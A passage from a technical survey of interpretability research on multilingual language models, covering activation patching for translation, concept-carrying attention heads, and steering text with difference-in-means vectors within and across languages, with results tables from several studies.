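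### Whether averaging improves translation

In these comparisons the patched model has more information than the unpatched one. The unpatched model is given a single, possibly ambiguous word, while the patched model is given an average that combines words from seven languages, which the experimenters already know to mean the same thing. A human translator would also do better with a list of seven synonyms, without knowing the languages any better.

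The same problem probably affects the experiment of Dumas and colleagues. The German "Schloss" can mean a lock or a castle, and a single German source prompt does not settle which. The Dutch and Russian words have the same two meanings, but Spanish and Chinese use a different word for each, so including them would help to settle the sense. The control used by Dumas and colleagues is consistent with this, since five more German prompts leave "Schloss" as ambiguous as before. Körner and colleagues give examples but no count, so how much of either gain comes from settling the sense is unknown.

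The other conditions in the EuroLLM experiment limit the claim further. When the output was English, a single prompt that copied an English word, without averaging, was the best source early in training. For Chinese and Russian output, the average did at least as well as English copying. Averaging can make up for an input word that the model reads badly, but even for these two languages, patched accuracy never exceeded what the model achieved by translating directly from English, its best input language.

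The same-pair patch, in which only the concept changes, gave accuracy equal to or lower than direct translation. Patching itself can therefore lower accuracy, probably because layers below 10 have already processed the original word and some of that information reaches the answer. The many-language average had to make up for this loss before it could show any gain, so its advantage over a vector from the same single language is somewhat larger than its net gain over direct translation suggests.

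Averaging raises translation accuracy scores for common nouns, mostly when the input is weak or ambiguous. The stronger evidence for shared concepts is that the average works at all. A vector built without any French or English caused the model to write the right English word in a French-to-English prompt, which is hard to explain if each language has its own unrelated set of concepts.

### Attention heads that carry concepts

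There is also evidence for a separation between concept and language that does not involve averaging. Each layer's attention has several heads, which can each move information from earlier positions to the current one. Researchers already knew about induction heads, which help a model repeat a sequence by copying it one token at a time. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found other heads that copy whole words.

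They identified the heads by patching. A prompt contains a string of random tokens followed by a word such as "waxwing", which the model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The random string then repeats, and the model has to continue with the same word. They scrambled the first half of the prompt and restored the output of one head at a time at the position just before the word. If this raised the probability of "ax", the token after next, the head was probably carrying the whole word and not only its first token.

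In the tests, the model had to translate a list of ten words, give synonyms or antonyms for them, or copy them exactly. In Llama 2 7B, disabling the concept heads damaged performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms but left the copying of nonsense intact. Disabling the token heads destroyed the copying of nonsense but left translation intact. With 32 token heads disabled, the model paraphrased a sentence it should have repeated word for word. Llama 3 8B and OLMo-2 7B behaved similarly, but in Pythia 6.9B disabling the token heads also damaged performance on the semantic tasks.

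Feucht and colleagues reused the translation prompts of Dumas and colleagues. They copied the outputs of the top concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt for "child" into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt for a different word, and the model wrote "child" in Chinese. The effect was strongest with 80 heads, about 8% of the 1,024 in Llama 2 7B. This patch used only one source prompt, so neither agreement among several languages nor selection among a word's senses can explain the effect.

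A different set of heads, called function-vector heads, determines the output language. These heads help a model infer a task from examples. When Feucht and colleagues copied these heads' outputs from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian prompt, the model translated the original German word into English instead of Russian. With the two interventions, researchers can therefore change either the concept or the output language without changing the other.

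The division is imperfect, because in both Llama models the head with the highest concept-copying score also has the highest function-vector score, by a large margin. The grading was also lenient, since an answer counted as correct if it contained the expected word or the expected word contained it. Feucht and colleagues warn that the concepts these heads carry can be expressed in several languages but are probably biased towards English.

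### Language information in the middle layers

Results from 2026 make it harder to think of the middle layers as language-neutral. Besides the clusters of parliamentary sentences in Llama 3.2 1B, *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* reports a test with about 200 languages, in which a linear classifier identified a sentence's language from the average of the sentence's activations. The classifier's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.91 at the first layer and at least 0.88 at every later layer.

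Among the parliamentary sentences, 98–99% of the activations at layer 8 were closer to the average for their own language than to the average for either of the other two. Language therefore affects an activation's overall position more than it would if content dominated. This doesn't refute a shared concept part, because the separate hypothesis of Dumas and colleagues also includes a language part in every activation, and that part can be large. But "language-agnostic" fairly describes only one component of an activation and is misleading as a description of the whole.

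Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) challenge the concept part more directly. In *Double Trouble*, they tested whether learning a second language changes how a model represents English concepts. They trained 40 small models with the same architecture and training recipe, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight languages. To compare two models, they rotated one model's activations to match the other's on 3,000 common English words, then measured where 1,000 other concepts fell along 50 contrasts, such as where "wedding dress" falls between red and white.

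In all 32 comparisons, the bilingual models differed more from the English-only models than English-only models with different random seeds differed from each other. Different second languages could shift the same concept in opposite directions. The effect persisted when both models were trained on equal amounts of English from separate documents, and on average it was largest in the middle layers, where the evidence for shared concepts is strongest.

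Mukherjee and colleagues' results therefore suggest that a shared concept is a blend whose content depends on which languages the model was trained on. Training on Chinese could hardly shift an English concept in a model that kept the two languages apart, so the shift is evidence that the languages share concepts, and also that those concepts are not language-neutral. The models have only 310 million parameters and were trained on at most about 100 million tokens. None of the four types of comparison replaced the second language with a different kind of English text, so some of the shift may have happened with any change in the training data.

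### How evenly languages share concepts

Sharing also depends on the direction of translation. In *Translated Summary Conditioning for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Wang, Vawda and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters, each on English and one other language. They patched a word from a copying prompt into a translation prompt and counted how often the model translated the patched word exactly. The figures below are percentages for 768 pairs of prompts, averaged over patches starting at layers 0 to 14.

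| Direction | Ordinary data | Summaries added separately | Summaries attached to English documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese to English | 39.8 | 37.2 | 58.8 |
| English to Japanese | 18.6 | 24.7 | 31.4 |
| Hindi to English | 52.7 | 45.6 | 52.3 |
| English to Hindi | 36.3 | 24.1 | 46.4 |
| Bengali to English | 37.3 | 29.7 | 46.1 |
| English to Bengali | 5.4 | 1.3 | 15.4 |

The last two columns are for models that were also trained on one-sentence summaries of the English documents, translated into the other language. Placing each summary directly before its English document gave a higher success rate in all six directions than adding the same summary as a separate document. This suggests that the way the training data pairs languages matters, as well as the amount of each language, though each column is based on one training run per language.

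All three languages show higher rates into English than out of it, which agrees with what Körner and colleagues found for output languages. The figures are weaker evidence on whether concept and language are separate. Wang and colleagues replace one Japanese word with another in a Japanese-to-English prompt. A model that entangles concept and language could pass this test by applying its ordinary Japanese-to-English step to the new word. Part of the gap between directions may also reflect how well the model spells Bengali or Japanese words rather than how it represents their meanings.

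Training a model on two languages together does not guarantee that knowledge learned in one carries over to the other, even when the languages are identical. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) used two copies of English with largely separate tokens, so the model had to treat them as different languages. Its measure of knowledge transfer from one copy to the other reached 59.9% when the copies shared the most frequent 2% of tokens, and 89.0% when they shared 64% of tokens. Common tokens appear to link the two copies. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) compared the concepts active in English sentences and in their Mandarin translations. The overlap beyond that of mismatched sentences was close to zero in GPT-2, a mainly English model, and larger in multilingual Llama and Qwen models.

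Yet models trained separately can develop similar structure. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compared models that had each learned a single language. On a standard similarity measure from 0 to 1, they averaged 0.78 across 36 language pairs for translated sentences and 0.17 for sentences that did not correspond. Similarity was higher for English and German (0.82) than for Chinese and Arabic (0.64).

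They then fitted a single rotation from the English model's activations to the German model's and patched a rotated English activation into a German prompt about a country's capital. In most cases the German model switched to the capital that answered the English prompt. Averaging across such models would be of little use without the rotation, because the same concept lies in a different direction in each. Zhou and colleagues' finding suggests that much of the arrangement of concepts comes from what languages describe, while training on several languages together helps to put the concepts in the same coordinates. The experiment with two copies of English suggests that joint training can fail to do this.

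Sharing across languages is also partial for grammar. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) examined subject-verb agreement in 29 languages and five model families. The models often reused some components across languages, mainly where the languages mark agreement openly and in comparable ways. Reuse depended more on whether two languages require the same operation than on which languages they were.

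Related languages also overlap in the directions that distinguish them. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) found that in Qwen-3-4B, after the space was rescaled, the directions for different pairs of languages were mostly close to perpendicular to each other, and the exceptions followed known relationships between languages. This supports the suspicion that averaging over related languages does not fully cancel their language-specific parts. If so, an average over Spanish, Chinese and Finnish should isolate a concept better than one over Spanish, Portuguese and Italian, provided the model reads all of these languages about equally well.

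## Steering text in one language with averaged vectors

The translation experiments changed one word at a time. Open-ended text is harder to steer, because the vector has to act on every token the model writes and the text has to stay fluent and relevant. Experimenters usually steer such text by adding a difference in means to the residual stream.

### The recipe

1. Collect examples with the target property and examples without it, preferably in pairs that differ in little else.
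2. Run the model on each example and record the residual stream at one layer and one token position.
3. Average the differences: s = (1/N) Σ [ a(x_i⁺) − a(x_i⁻) ].
4. Multiply s by a strength λ.
5. Add the result at the same layer at every step while the model writes, so that h_t becomes h_t + λs.

Experiments differ in their choice of examples and token positions. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) used 100 pairs of texts per property and recorded the activation at the last token, which can draw on the whole text. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used 72 responses that mention a concept, written by GPT-4o-mini, and 72 ordinary responses, written by the model to be steered, and averaged the activations over all tokens. Because different models wrote the two sets, some of the difference between the models' writing also ends up in the vector.

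In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) chose the steering layer by trying every layer on validation questions. The best layer hardly varied between datasets, so they used layer 13 of 32 for all datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat.

### Setting the strength

If s is not rescaled, a strength of 1 moves the average negative example exactly onto the average positive one, because μ₋ + s = μ₊. A strength of 5 moves it past the positive average by four times the distance between the two averages, into a region where the model probably produced few activations during training.

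Some geometry helps to explain why the text then falls apart. Take two activations from different points in a text, equally long and at right angles to each other and to s. Let r be the length of λs divided by the length of either activation. Before steering, the cosine between the two activations is 0. After steering it is

r² / (1 + r²)

which is 0.5 for r = 1, 0.8 for r = 2 and 0.96 for r = 5. With a large r, later layers receive nearly the same input at every position, whatever the context, so the model tends to write the same words again and again. Each repeated word also joins the context for the next one.

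The usual solution is to try several strengths and score the results. Wu and colleagues tried 14 for each concept, chose the best on five instructions and tested it on five others. GPT-4o-mini gave every response 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept (C), for relevance to the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean

O = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

or 0 if any of the three is 0. A response full of the concept that ignores the instruction scores 0, and so does a good answer without the concept. Raising the strength lowered relevance for every steering method, so the best strength is always a compromise.

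### Steering summaries

Braun and colleagues tested the method on a practical task, writing summaries. They steered 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, ranging from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, to change the topic, sentiment, toxicity or reading difficulty of the summaries. The models summarised chat dialogues, news articles and scientific papers, usually 250 documents per setting, with steering strengths from −5 to 5. For comparison, they also wrote prompts that encouraged or discouraged each property.

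These are the averages for news summaries by the 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Positive steering and the encouraging prompt are both meant to make the text simpler, so lower reading-difficulty scores are better.

| Setting | Sentiment | Topic | Reading difficulty | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, strength −2 | −0.55 | 0.02 | 6.69 | 0.00 |
| Steering, strength −1 | −0.30 | 0.10 | 6.52 | 0.00 |
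| Discouraging prompt | −0.30 | 0.13 | 7.19 | 0.00 |
| Neutral prompt | −0.08 | 0.14 | 6.00 | 0.00 |
| Encouraging prompt | 0.27 | 0.16 | 5.00 | 0.01 |
| Steering, strength 1 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 4.94 | 0.00 |
| Steering, strength 2 | 0.79 | 0.25 | 5.40 | 0.10 |

At strength 1, steering did about as well as the encouraging prompt. At strength 2, it had a much larger effect on sentiment and topic, but the summaries were less simple than at strength 1.

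At strengths above 2, text quality fell sharply in all the models. The models first invented facts that fitted the vector, more often when steering sentiment than when steering reading difficulty. At higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the vector. The sentiment classifiers do not account for factual accuracy, so some of the measured gain at high strengths may come from invented good news.

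Unlike the other properties, toxicity usually appeared only above strength 2, probably because safety training had taught the models to avoid it. Text quality already dropped substantially above strength 1. Side effects on the other properties were rare, though steering Qwen 32B towards toxicity also made its summaries more negative.

Larger models stayed coherent at steering strengths that ruined the output of smaller ones. They also followed prompts better. Steering gave more control than prompting in the small models, but in the large ones the two were about equal, and prompting hardly affected quality. Combining them worked best. In Gemma 12B, a prompt plus steering at a strength of 0.5 shifted sentiment as far as steering alone did at about 1.5.

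### Effects that reverse

An average over 250 summaries can hide many that did not change or that moved the wrong way. Tan and colleagues looked at individual inputs in 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them about a model's personality or attitudes. For each input, they subtracted the other answer's score from the target answer's score, before the softmax, at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They took the slope of the best-fitting line through these differences as the effect of steering on that input.

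In every dataset, the slope varied widely and was negative for some inputs. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the inputs.

The answer letters explain part of this. A vector added just before the unembedding would push the score of "A" relative to "B" in roughly the same direction for every question, which helps when A is the target answer and hurts when B is. A vector added at layer 13 avoids this only if later layers combine it with information about which letter stands for which answer. Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters in the training data, but in many datasets the vector still worked much better when the target answer had one particular letter, such as B in a dataset about corrigibility (accepting correction). Much of the variation remained unexplained even after they accounted for the letters and for "Yes" and "No".

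They also added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors from ordinary prompts mostly still worked, but less well on average. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the added instruction. This is a drawback because steering is most useful for behaviour the model does not already show.

Braun looked for the cause in the training activations of 36 of these datasets. In Llama 2 7B Chat, about a third of all test questions moved the wrong way, with a range of 3% to 50% between datasets. Two measurements predicted success: agreement among the training differences (the average cosine between each pair's difference and the final vector) and separation between the positive and negative examples. To measure separation, Braun projected the positive and negative activations onto the steering direction and computed

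d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2)

where m and σ² are the mean and variance of each group. When the groups overlapped, steering was weaker and reversed more often. An experimenter can calculate both numbers before steering anything, which makes them useful as a cheap warning. However, the evidence comes from one older model choosing between two answers, and nobody should assume that the same thresholds apply to free text.

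Braun then tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, with and without instructions, solved examples and a filled-in answer. The vectors for the same behaviour pointed in different directions (cosines from 0.07 to 0.86) but worked about equally well. With each style, between 29% and 43% of the test questions moved the wrong way. Braun concludes that no single direction for these behaviours suits every input, which would mean that better training prompts will not help much.

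### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

AxBench compares steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, taken from the labels of sparse autoencoder features for Google's Gemma 2 models. Averaged over two models and two layers of each, prompting scored 0.894 out of 2, fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation 0.615, difference in means 0.239 and sparse autoencoder features 0.165. A response with at least partial marks on all three criteria scores at least 1, so at most 24% of the responses steered with difference in means reached that level, compared with at least about 45% of the prompted responses.

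The same difference-in-means vectors also distinguished texts with a concept from texts without it about as well as any method tested, with an average score of 0.942, where 1 is perfect. A linear probe detected concepts equally well (0.940) but scored only 0.098 when Wu and colleagues steered with its direction. This is another case in which a direction that detected a concept well steered poorly, and it fits the proof that difference in means is the safest direction to add.

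The setup somewhat favours prompting, because each concept comes as a short description that can go straight into a prompt, and the judge grades the response against the same description. Poor automatic labels may also have lowered the autoencoders' scores. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled the features with supervision and came close to the benchmark's score for low-rank adaptation.

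By 2026, steering methods that learn their intervention had overtaken prompting on AxBench. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) replaces the fixed average vector with an intervention trained to reproduce the changes that a prompt makes in a model's activations, with a strength that varies from token to token. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) replaces it with a trained network that takes a description of a concept and moves the activations in several small steps.

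In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods more broadly. The table compares their results with AxBench scores for the same model, Gemma 2 9B, steered only at layer 20. All figures except the AxBench scores are changes from the unsteered model on English prompts, on scales from 0 to 2.

| Method | AxBench score | Overall gain | Concept gain | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
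|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.028 | 1.084 | 0.038 | 0.042 |
| Imitating a prompt, all layers | – | 1.180 | 1.410 | 0.198 | 0.104 |
| Learned small steps | 1.185 | 0.854 | 1.150 | 0.412 | 0.183 |
| Low-rank adaptation | 0.602 | 0.690 | 0.819 | 0.187 | 0.105 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.346 | 0.457 | 0.379 | 0.138 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.191 | 0.079 | 0.199 | 0.303 | 0.232 |
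| Rotation, norm kept | – | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 0.073 |
| Vector from shuffled labels | – | 0.027 | 0.034 | 0.016 | 0.026 |

Difference in means did about equally badly in both benchmarks. Yang and colleagues had one model write both responses to the same instruction in each training pair, so the loose contrasts in AxBench are probably not the main reason the method did badly there. Even at the steering strength with the best overall score, the method lost almost as much relevance as it gained in concept expression.

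The method with small learned steps beat prompting on AxBench but not in Yang and colleagues' tests, possibly because they chose a single strength for all concepts. AxBench uses a separate strength for each concept, which helps any method with a strength to tune. The method that imitates a prompt kept its lead in overall gain, but with a greater loss of relevance and fluency.

Yang and colleagues also combined eleven side effects, including losses in knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and safety, into one score. Any steering method that expressed concepts more strongly than prompting also had a larger combined side effect. This held for the 9B model under 99.9% of random weightings of the eleven side effects, and under 92% when a few of them dominated the weighting.

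GPT-4o-mini judged concept, relevance and fluency in both benchmarks. In a small check for AxBench, its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.58, about as well as the human raters agreed with one another (0.57). This agreement is only moderate, but the gap between prompting and difference in means is too large for noisy judging to explain.

### Removing noise from the examples

The denoising method of Zhao and colleagues addresses irrelevant features of the training examples that survive averaging. To decide which sparse autoencoder features to amplify, it scores each one by

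|mean₊ − mean₋| / (σ₊² + σ₋²)

so that a feature ranks high if it differs between the positive and negative examples and varies little within each group. It then multiplies the top features by a factor between 10 and 100.

The success rate is the net share of responses that steering moved in the intended direction. With difference in means, it rose from 20% to 36% for political speech, the largest gain among the six concepts, but only from 28% to 30% for corrigibility. For sentiment in tweets, where plain steering did slightly worse than no steering, it rose from −2% to 2%. Amplifying the other features instead usually lowered the success rate, which supports the idea that they contain mostly noise.

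The size of the gains is less certain. With 50 prompts per concept, chance alone moves a 30% success rate by about 6 points, and five of the six gains were no larger than that. Zhao and colleagues tried seven feature counts and five multipliers for the Llama model. If the published figures come from the best of these 35 combinations, the comparison favours the new method, because the plain version has neither setting to tune.

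### Choosing the token by attention

The recipe can also fail when the experimenter records activations at a position that contains little of the concept. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) examined this with 512 concepts in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model for its thoughts on 400 short statements, and for half of them first told it to play a role, such as someone afraid of marriage. Every prompt ended with the same four template tokens, which mark the start of the assistant's turn. The percentages below are the share of concepts they could steer with vectors from each position.

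| Token position | Fears | Love of a place | Personas | Academic experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5 | 76.7 | 46.4 | 36.3 | 72.5 | 61.3 |
| "assistant" | 9.3 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 13.5 | 78.8 | 26.6 |
| Closing marker | 10.3 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 54.7 | 99.0 | 49.3 |
| Newline | 12.1 | 23.3 | 33.4 | 33.9 | 96.9 | 39.9 |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7 | 77.9 | 62.7 | 78.6 | 99.0 | 78.2 |

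The opening marker works for three quarters of the fears. An experimenter who used only the closing marker, two tokens later, as earlier work did, would wrongly conclude that most fears cannot be steered.

The repair relies on how the concept reaches the end of the prompt. Information about the role can get to a template token only through attention, so at each layer the method chooses the token that pays the most attention to the role instruction:

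t = argmax_t max_p Σ_j A_{t,j}(p)

Here A_{t,j}(p) is the attention from token t to token j of the instruction in prompt p. Using attention raised the average from 49.3% to 78.2%. The best single position already reached 61.3%, so part of the improvement comes from correcting a poor earlier choice of position. Most of the rest comes from the academic experts. For the other types, attention did about as well as the best fixed token, without the trial and error needed to find that token.

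The full method, which also uses the amount of attention as a training label and selects layers with a statistical test, steered about 95% of the concepts. These figures are for vectors from a supervised learning algorithm, but Davarmanesh and colleagues saw similar gains from token selection when they computed the vectors by difference in means.

This result and Braun's finding that different training prompts work equally well can both hold, because the experiments measured different things. Davarmanesh and colleagues checked whether a concept appeared in free text, while Braun counted how often steering moved an answer the wrong way. A better position can make a concept steerable without making the effect the same for every input.

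### Keeping the norm

Adding a vector usually makes the activation longer. If the vector is as long as the activation and at right angles to it, the sum is 41% longer than the original. Norm-preserving methods turn the activation towards the concept instead and keep its length (its norm) fixed. With θ as the angle between h and the concept vector v, and hats marking vectors of length 1, a rotation through a fraction t of that angle gives

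h̃ = ‖h‖ [ sin((1 − t)θ) ĥ + sin(tθ) v̂ ] / sin θ

Rotation is meant to keep steered activations close to those the model normally produces. But in the example above, rotating halfway gives the same direction as adding the vector, but a different length. Most models rescale each layer's input before processing it, so the length mainly affects the relative weight of what later layers add. Rotation therefore cannot prevent the loss of context under strong steering, because that loss comes from the change in direction.

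Yang and colleagues found almost no benefit from their rotation method on open-ended text. Its overall gain in Gemma 2 9B was 0.022, slightly below the 0.027 gain from a vector made with shuffled labels. In the 2B model, it did better than the shuffled vector (0.054 against −0.006) but much worse than ordinary difference in means (0.219). They tested one version of rotation at one layer, and other versions may do better.

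### General ability, and when a prompt is enough

Steering can also damage abilities unrelated to the target. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested a method that steers Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty only where an activation falls on the dishonest side of a boundary. Activations from neutral text also fell on that side, so the method steered harmless inputs too, and accuracy on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, dropped by 16 points. The same method left general ability largely intact when the target was compassion.

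At low strengths, some vectors slightly improved Gemma 2 2B's MMLU accuracy, and Yang and colleagues found that reversing those vectors removed the gain or turned it into a loss. The concept itself apparently interacts with the ability that the test measures, so the damage from steering is not always a general effect of disturbing the model.

When a property is easy to describe and the model is large enough to follow instructions well, a prompt generally works at least as well as an averaged vector and reduces quality less. Averaged vectors are more useful in small models and when the experimenter wants to adjust the strength gradually. They can also make a prompt more effective. *Steer Like the LLM* found that adding steering to a prompt consistently improved instruction following over the prompt alone, though some models became less coherent.

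## Steering text across languages with pooled vectors

The translation experiments suggest that a vector averaged over several languages can represent a noun at least as well as a vector from one language. To steer longer text, an experimenter can build the vector from English examples, from examples in the language the model is writing, or from a pool of languages. Pooling should help if the languages share most of the direction for a property, and hurt if each language has its own direction. Figurative language is a hard case because idioms and irony depend heavily on the wording of a particular language.

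### Metaphors and idioms

In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) studied idiom, metaphor, irony and sarcasm in English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian and German. For each language and figure of speech, they computed the difference between the mean activations for up to 500 figurative examples and for the same number of literal image captions. They then gave the model a new literal caption, asked it to continue the sentence, and added the vector at one layer to every token of the prompt. Each vector was as long as a typical activation at that layer, which is enough to noticeably weaken the context's influence.

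DeepSeek-v4-flash judged whether each continuation contained the intended figure. Its labels agreed with a human annotator's on 93.5% of 800 English and Chinese outputs.

Vectors from one language clearly affected text in another. Over 408 comparisons in four models, each with a different source and target language, the share of continuations with the intended figure rose from 12.1% to 20.4%. The gain was significant in 233 comparisons, and there was a significant loss in 6. Most of the effect came from metaphor:

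| Figure of speech | Comparisons | Unsteered (%) | Steered (%) | Significant gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphor | 120 | 32.2 | 49.4 | 93 |
| Idiom | 120 | 5.8 | 11.4 | 72 |
| Irony | 120 | 2.6 | 7.7 | 58 |
| Sarcasm | 48 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 10 |

Even vectors from the same language barely increased sarcasm, and raising the steering strength did not help. In English continuations by Qwen3-8B, sarcasm stayed at 0–1% at every strength tried at the main layer. Raising the strength from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the share of incoherent text from 0% to 72%.

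In Qwen3-8B, Bengali vectors raised the rate in other languages by 22.6 points on average (over idiom, metaphor and irony), more than vectors from any other language. But vectors from other languages lowered the rate in Bengali text by 0.7 points. German showed the reverse pattern, as its vectors raised the rate in other languages by 6.7 points, while vectors from other languages raised the rate in German text by 19.4 points. This may be partly because German vectors rest on fewer examples for metaphor and irony.

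The results for Bengali text are probably poor because the model is less able to write figures of speech in Bengali. When Liu and colleagues asked directly for the figure of speech, Qwen3-8B produced it in 21% of Bengali continuations, compared with 45–66% in the other languages. Ministral 3 8B did so in 61% of Bengali continuations, and vectors from other languages also worked better on its Bengali text than on Qwen3-8B's, with gains of 4 to 9 points. The judge is also less reliable in Bengali, particularly for metaphor.

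### The shared direction and the residual

To find out why the vectors transfer, Liu and colleagues split each language's own vector into two parts. Let v be the Italian metaphor vector, scaled to length 1, and let m be the average of the metaphor vectors from the other five languages, also scaled to length 1. Then

v = (v·m) m + u

where u is at right angles to m. The first part is what the Italian vector has in common with the other languages. The residual is u rescaled to length 1. They steered with v, m and the residual at the same strength.

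If v·m is 0.8, then u has length 0.6, and rescaling makes it 1.67 times as long. The rescaled residual therefore has a larger component along the purely Italian directions than the original vector did. If it still steers less well, those directions probably did not account for most of the original vector's steering effect.

Each entry in the table is the percentage of continuations with the intended figure, averaged over the four models. The column for one other language also averages over separate trials with each source language.

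| Language of the text | Unsteered | Random vector | Own vector | One other language | Mean of other languages | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.9 | 16.0 | 23.1 | 24.2 | 27.2 | 13.8 |
| Chinese | 14.9 | 15.8 | 23.8 | 20.9 | 22.7 | 20.5 |
| Bengali | 3.0 | 2.9 | 8.9 | 4.6 | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| Spanish | 9.9 | 8.8 | 16.1 | 19.7 | 22.8 | 8.1 |
| Italian | 12.4 | 12.6 | 24.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 20.1 |
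| German | 12.5 | 12.6 | 24.3 | 27.0 | 29.7 | 15.7 |

Random vectors of the same length changed the rate by at most about a point, so a disturbance of this size does not produce figures of speech by itself. The mean of the other languages' vectors did better than the average single-language vector in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and language. Without examples in the target language, pooling the other languages is therefore a better choice than picking one at random.

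The comparison with the language's own vector is closer. The pooled vector did at least as well in 15 of the 24 combinations, including all those for English, Spanish and German but none for Bengali. With each figure of speech counted separately, the pooled vector was better in 42 cases, worse in 42 and equal in 4.

The residual did worse than the language's complete vector in all 24 combinations. It had no useful effect in English and Spanish but kept much of the complete vector's effect in Chinese and Italian. For Italian metaphors in Qwen3-8B, the residual raised the rate by 48.0 points and the complete vector by 55.8. The Italian examples therefore contain something that steers towards metaphor but isn't shared with the other languages. It could be the way Italian expresses metaphors or a peculiarity of the Italian dataset, since the examples for most languages come from different sources.

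### What the shared direction contains

All of these vectors contrast figurative writing with image captions, so the pooled metaphor vector could represent lively prose in general. To check this, Liu and colleagues built another average from the same languages but other figures of speech. For metaphor, they averaged the vectors for idiom, irony and sarcasm.

On English and Chinese text, the intended figure of speech appeared in 16.1% of continuations without steering, 25.3% when steering with the average vector for that figure, and 22.8% with the average for a different one. The wrong average thus produced almost three quarters of the gain from the right one. In Llama and Ministral the two averages worked about equally well, and for Chinese metaphors the wrong average worked better in three of the four models. Much of the shared direction is evidently not specific to one figure of speech.

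A smaller experiment gives better evidence that a vector can carry metaphor itself across languages. For each language, it used 50 pairs of metaphorical and literal sentences with nearly the same meaning, such as "His words were daggers to her heart" and "His words deeply hurt her emotionally", so the difference between captions and livelier text cannot explain the resulting vectors. In Qwen3-8B, the vector from Chinese pairs raised the share of English continuations with a metaphor from 30% to 83%, and the vector from English pairs raised the share in Chinese from 49% to 83%. These results call for some caution because DeepSeek-v4-flash both wrote the pairs and judged the results.

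The steered text was also less coherent. With vectors from other languages, the share of Qwen3-8B's continuations that were mostly or wholly incoherent rose from 1.5% to 20.9%, a larger increase than that in figures of speech (from 8.5% to 20.0%). The share that contained the figure and were still understandable and related to the caption rose from 8.5% to 17.9%. On this stricter measure, the pooled vector did better than the language's own vector in all four models, by 0.6 to 3.2 points.

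Prompting was much more effective than steering. Qwen3-8B produced the figure in 51% of continuations when asked for it, and the text was more coherent.

### Sentiment from word lists

Many languages lack large collections of labelled sentences, but word lists are easier to obtain. Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026), in *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, used a list of English words that people had rated from 0 (unpleasant) to 1 (pleasant), along with automatic translations into ten other languages. They kept words rated above 0.8 as positive and below 0.2 as negative, averaged the activations over each word's tokens, and subtracted the mean for negative words from the mean for positive words. They built one vector from the English list alone and another from all eleven lists together.

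The steering added only the coordinates of each vector that a classifier had used to separate positive from negative words. In early tests on Qwen and Llama, adding all the coordinates often produced gibberish.

The models were small base models without instruction training. Each received 1,000 neutral prompts per language, such as "He turned on the computer", and continued each prompt twice, once steered towards positive sentiment and once towards negative. A continuation counted as a success if GPT-4.1 classified it as having the intended sentiment and it stayed in the language of the prompt. Each percentage below is the success rate for the best of three choices of layers.

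| Language | Gemma 3 4B, English | Gemma 3 4B, pooled | Qwen3 4B, English | Qwen3 4B, pooled | Llama 3.2 3B, English | Llama 3.2 3B, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.0 | 94.3 | 44.5 | 45.1 | 66.4 | 65.8 |
| German | 90.7 | 90.5 | 45.4 | 46.1 | 53.8 | 53.4 |
| Chinese | 86.8 | 86.2 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 34.3 | 33.1 |
| Japanese | 80.2 | 76.8 | 23.9 | 23.5 | 20.8 | 18.9 |
| Indonesian | 82.3 | 82.0 | 42.9 | 46.8 | 38.6 | 37.0 |
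| Icelandic | 62.3 | 66.8 | 12.1 | 10.9 | 20.0 | 23.1 |
| Estonian | 78.0 | 77.8 | 19.2 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 25.4 |
| Basque | 54.7 | 60.7 | 9.2 | 12.2 | 19.6 | 20.4 |
| Hausa | 54.6 | 58.9 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 9.3 | 9.6 |
| Javanese | 37.8 | 37.9 | 10.2 | 9.8 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Sundanese | 25.6 | 27.2 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 7.5 | 5.9 |

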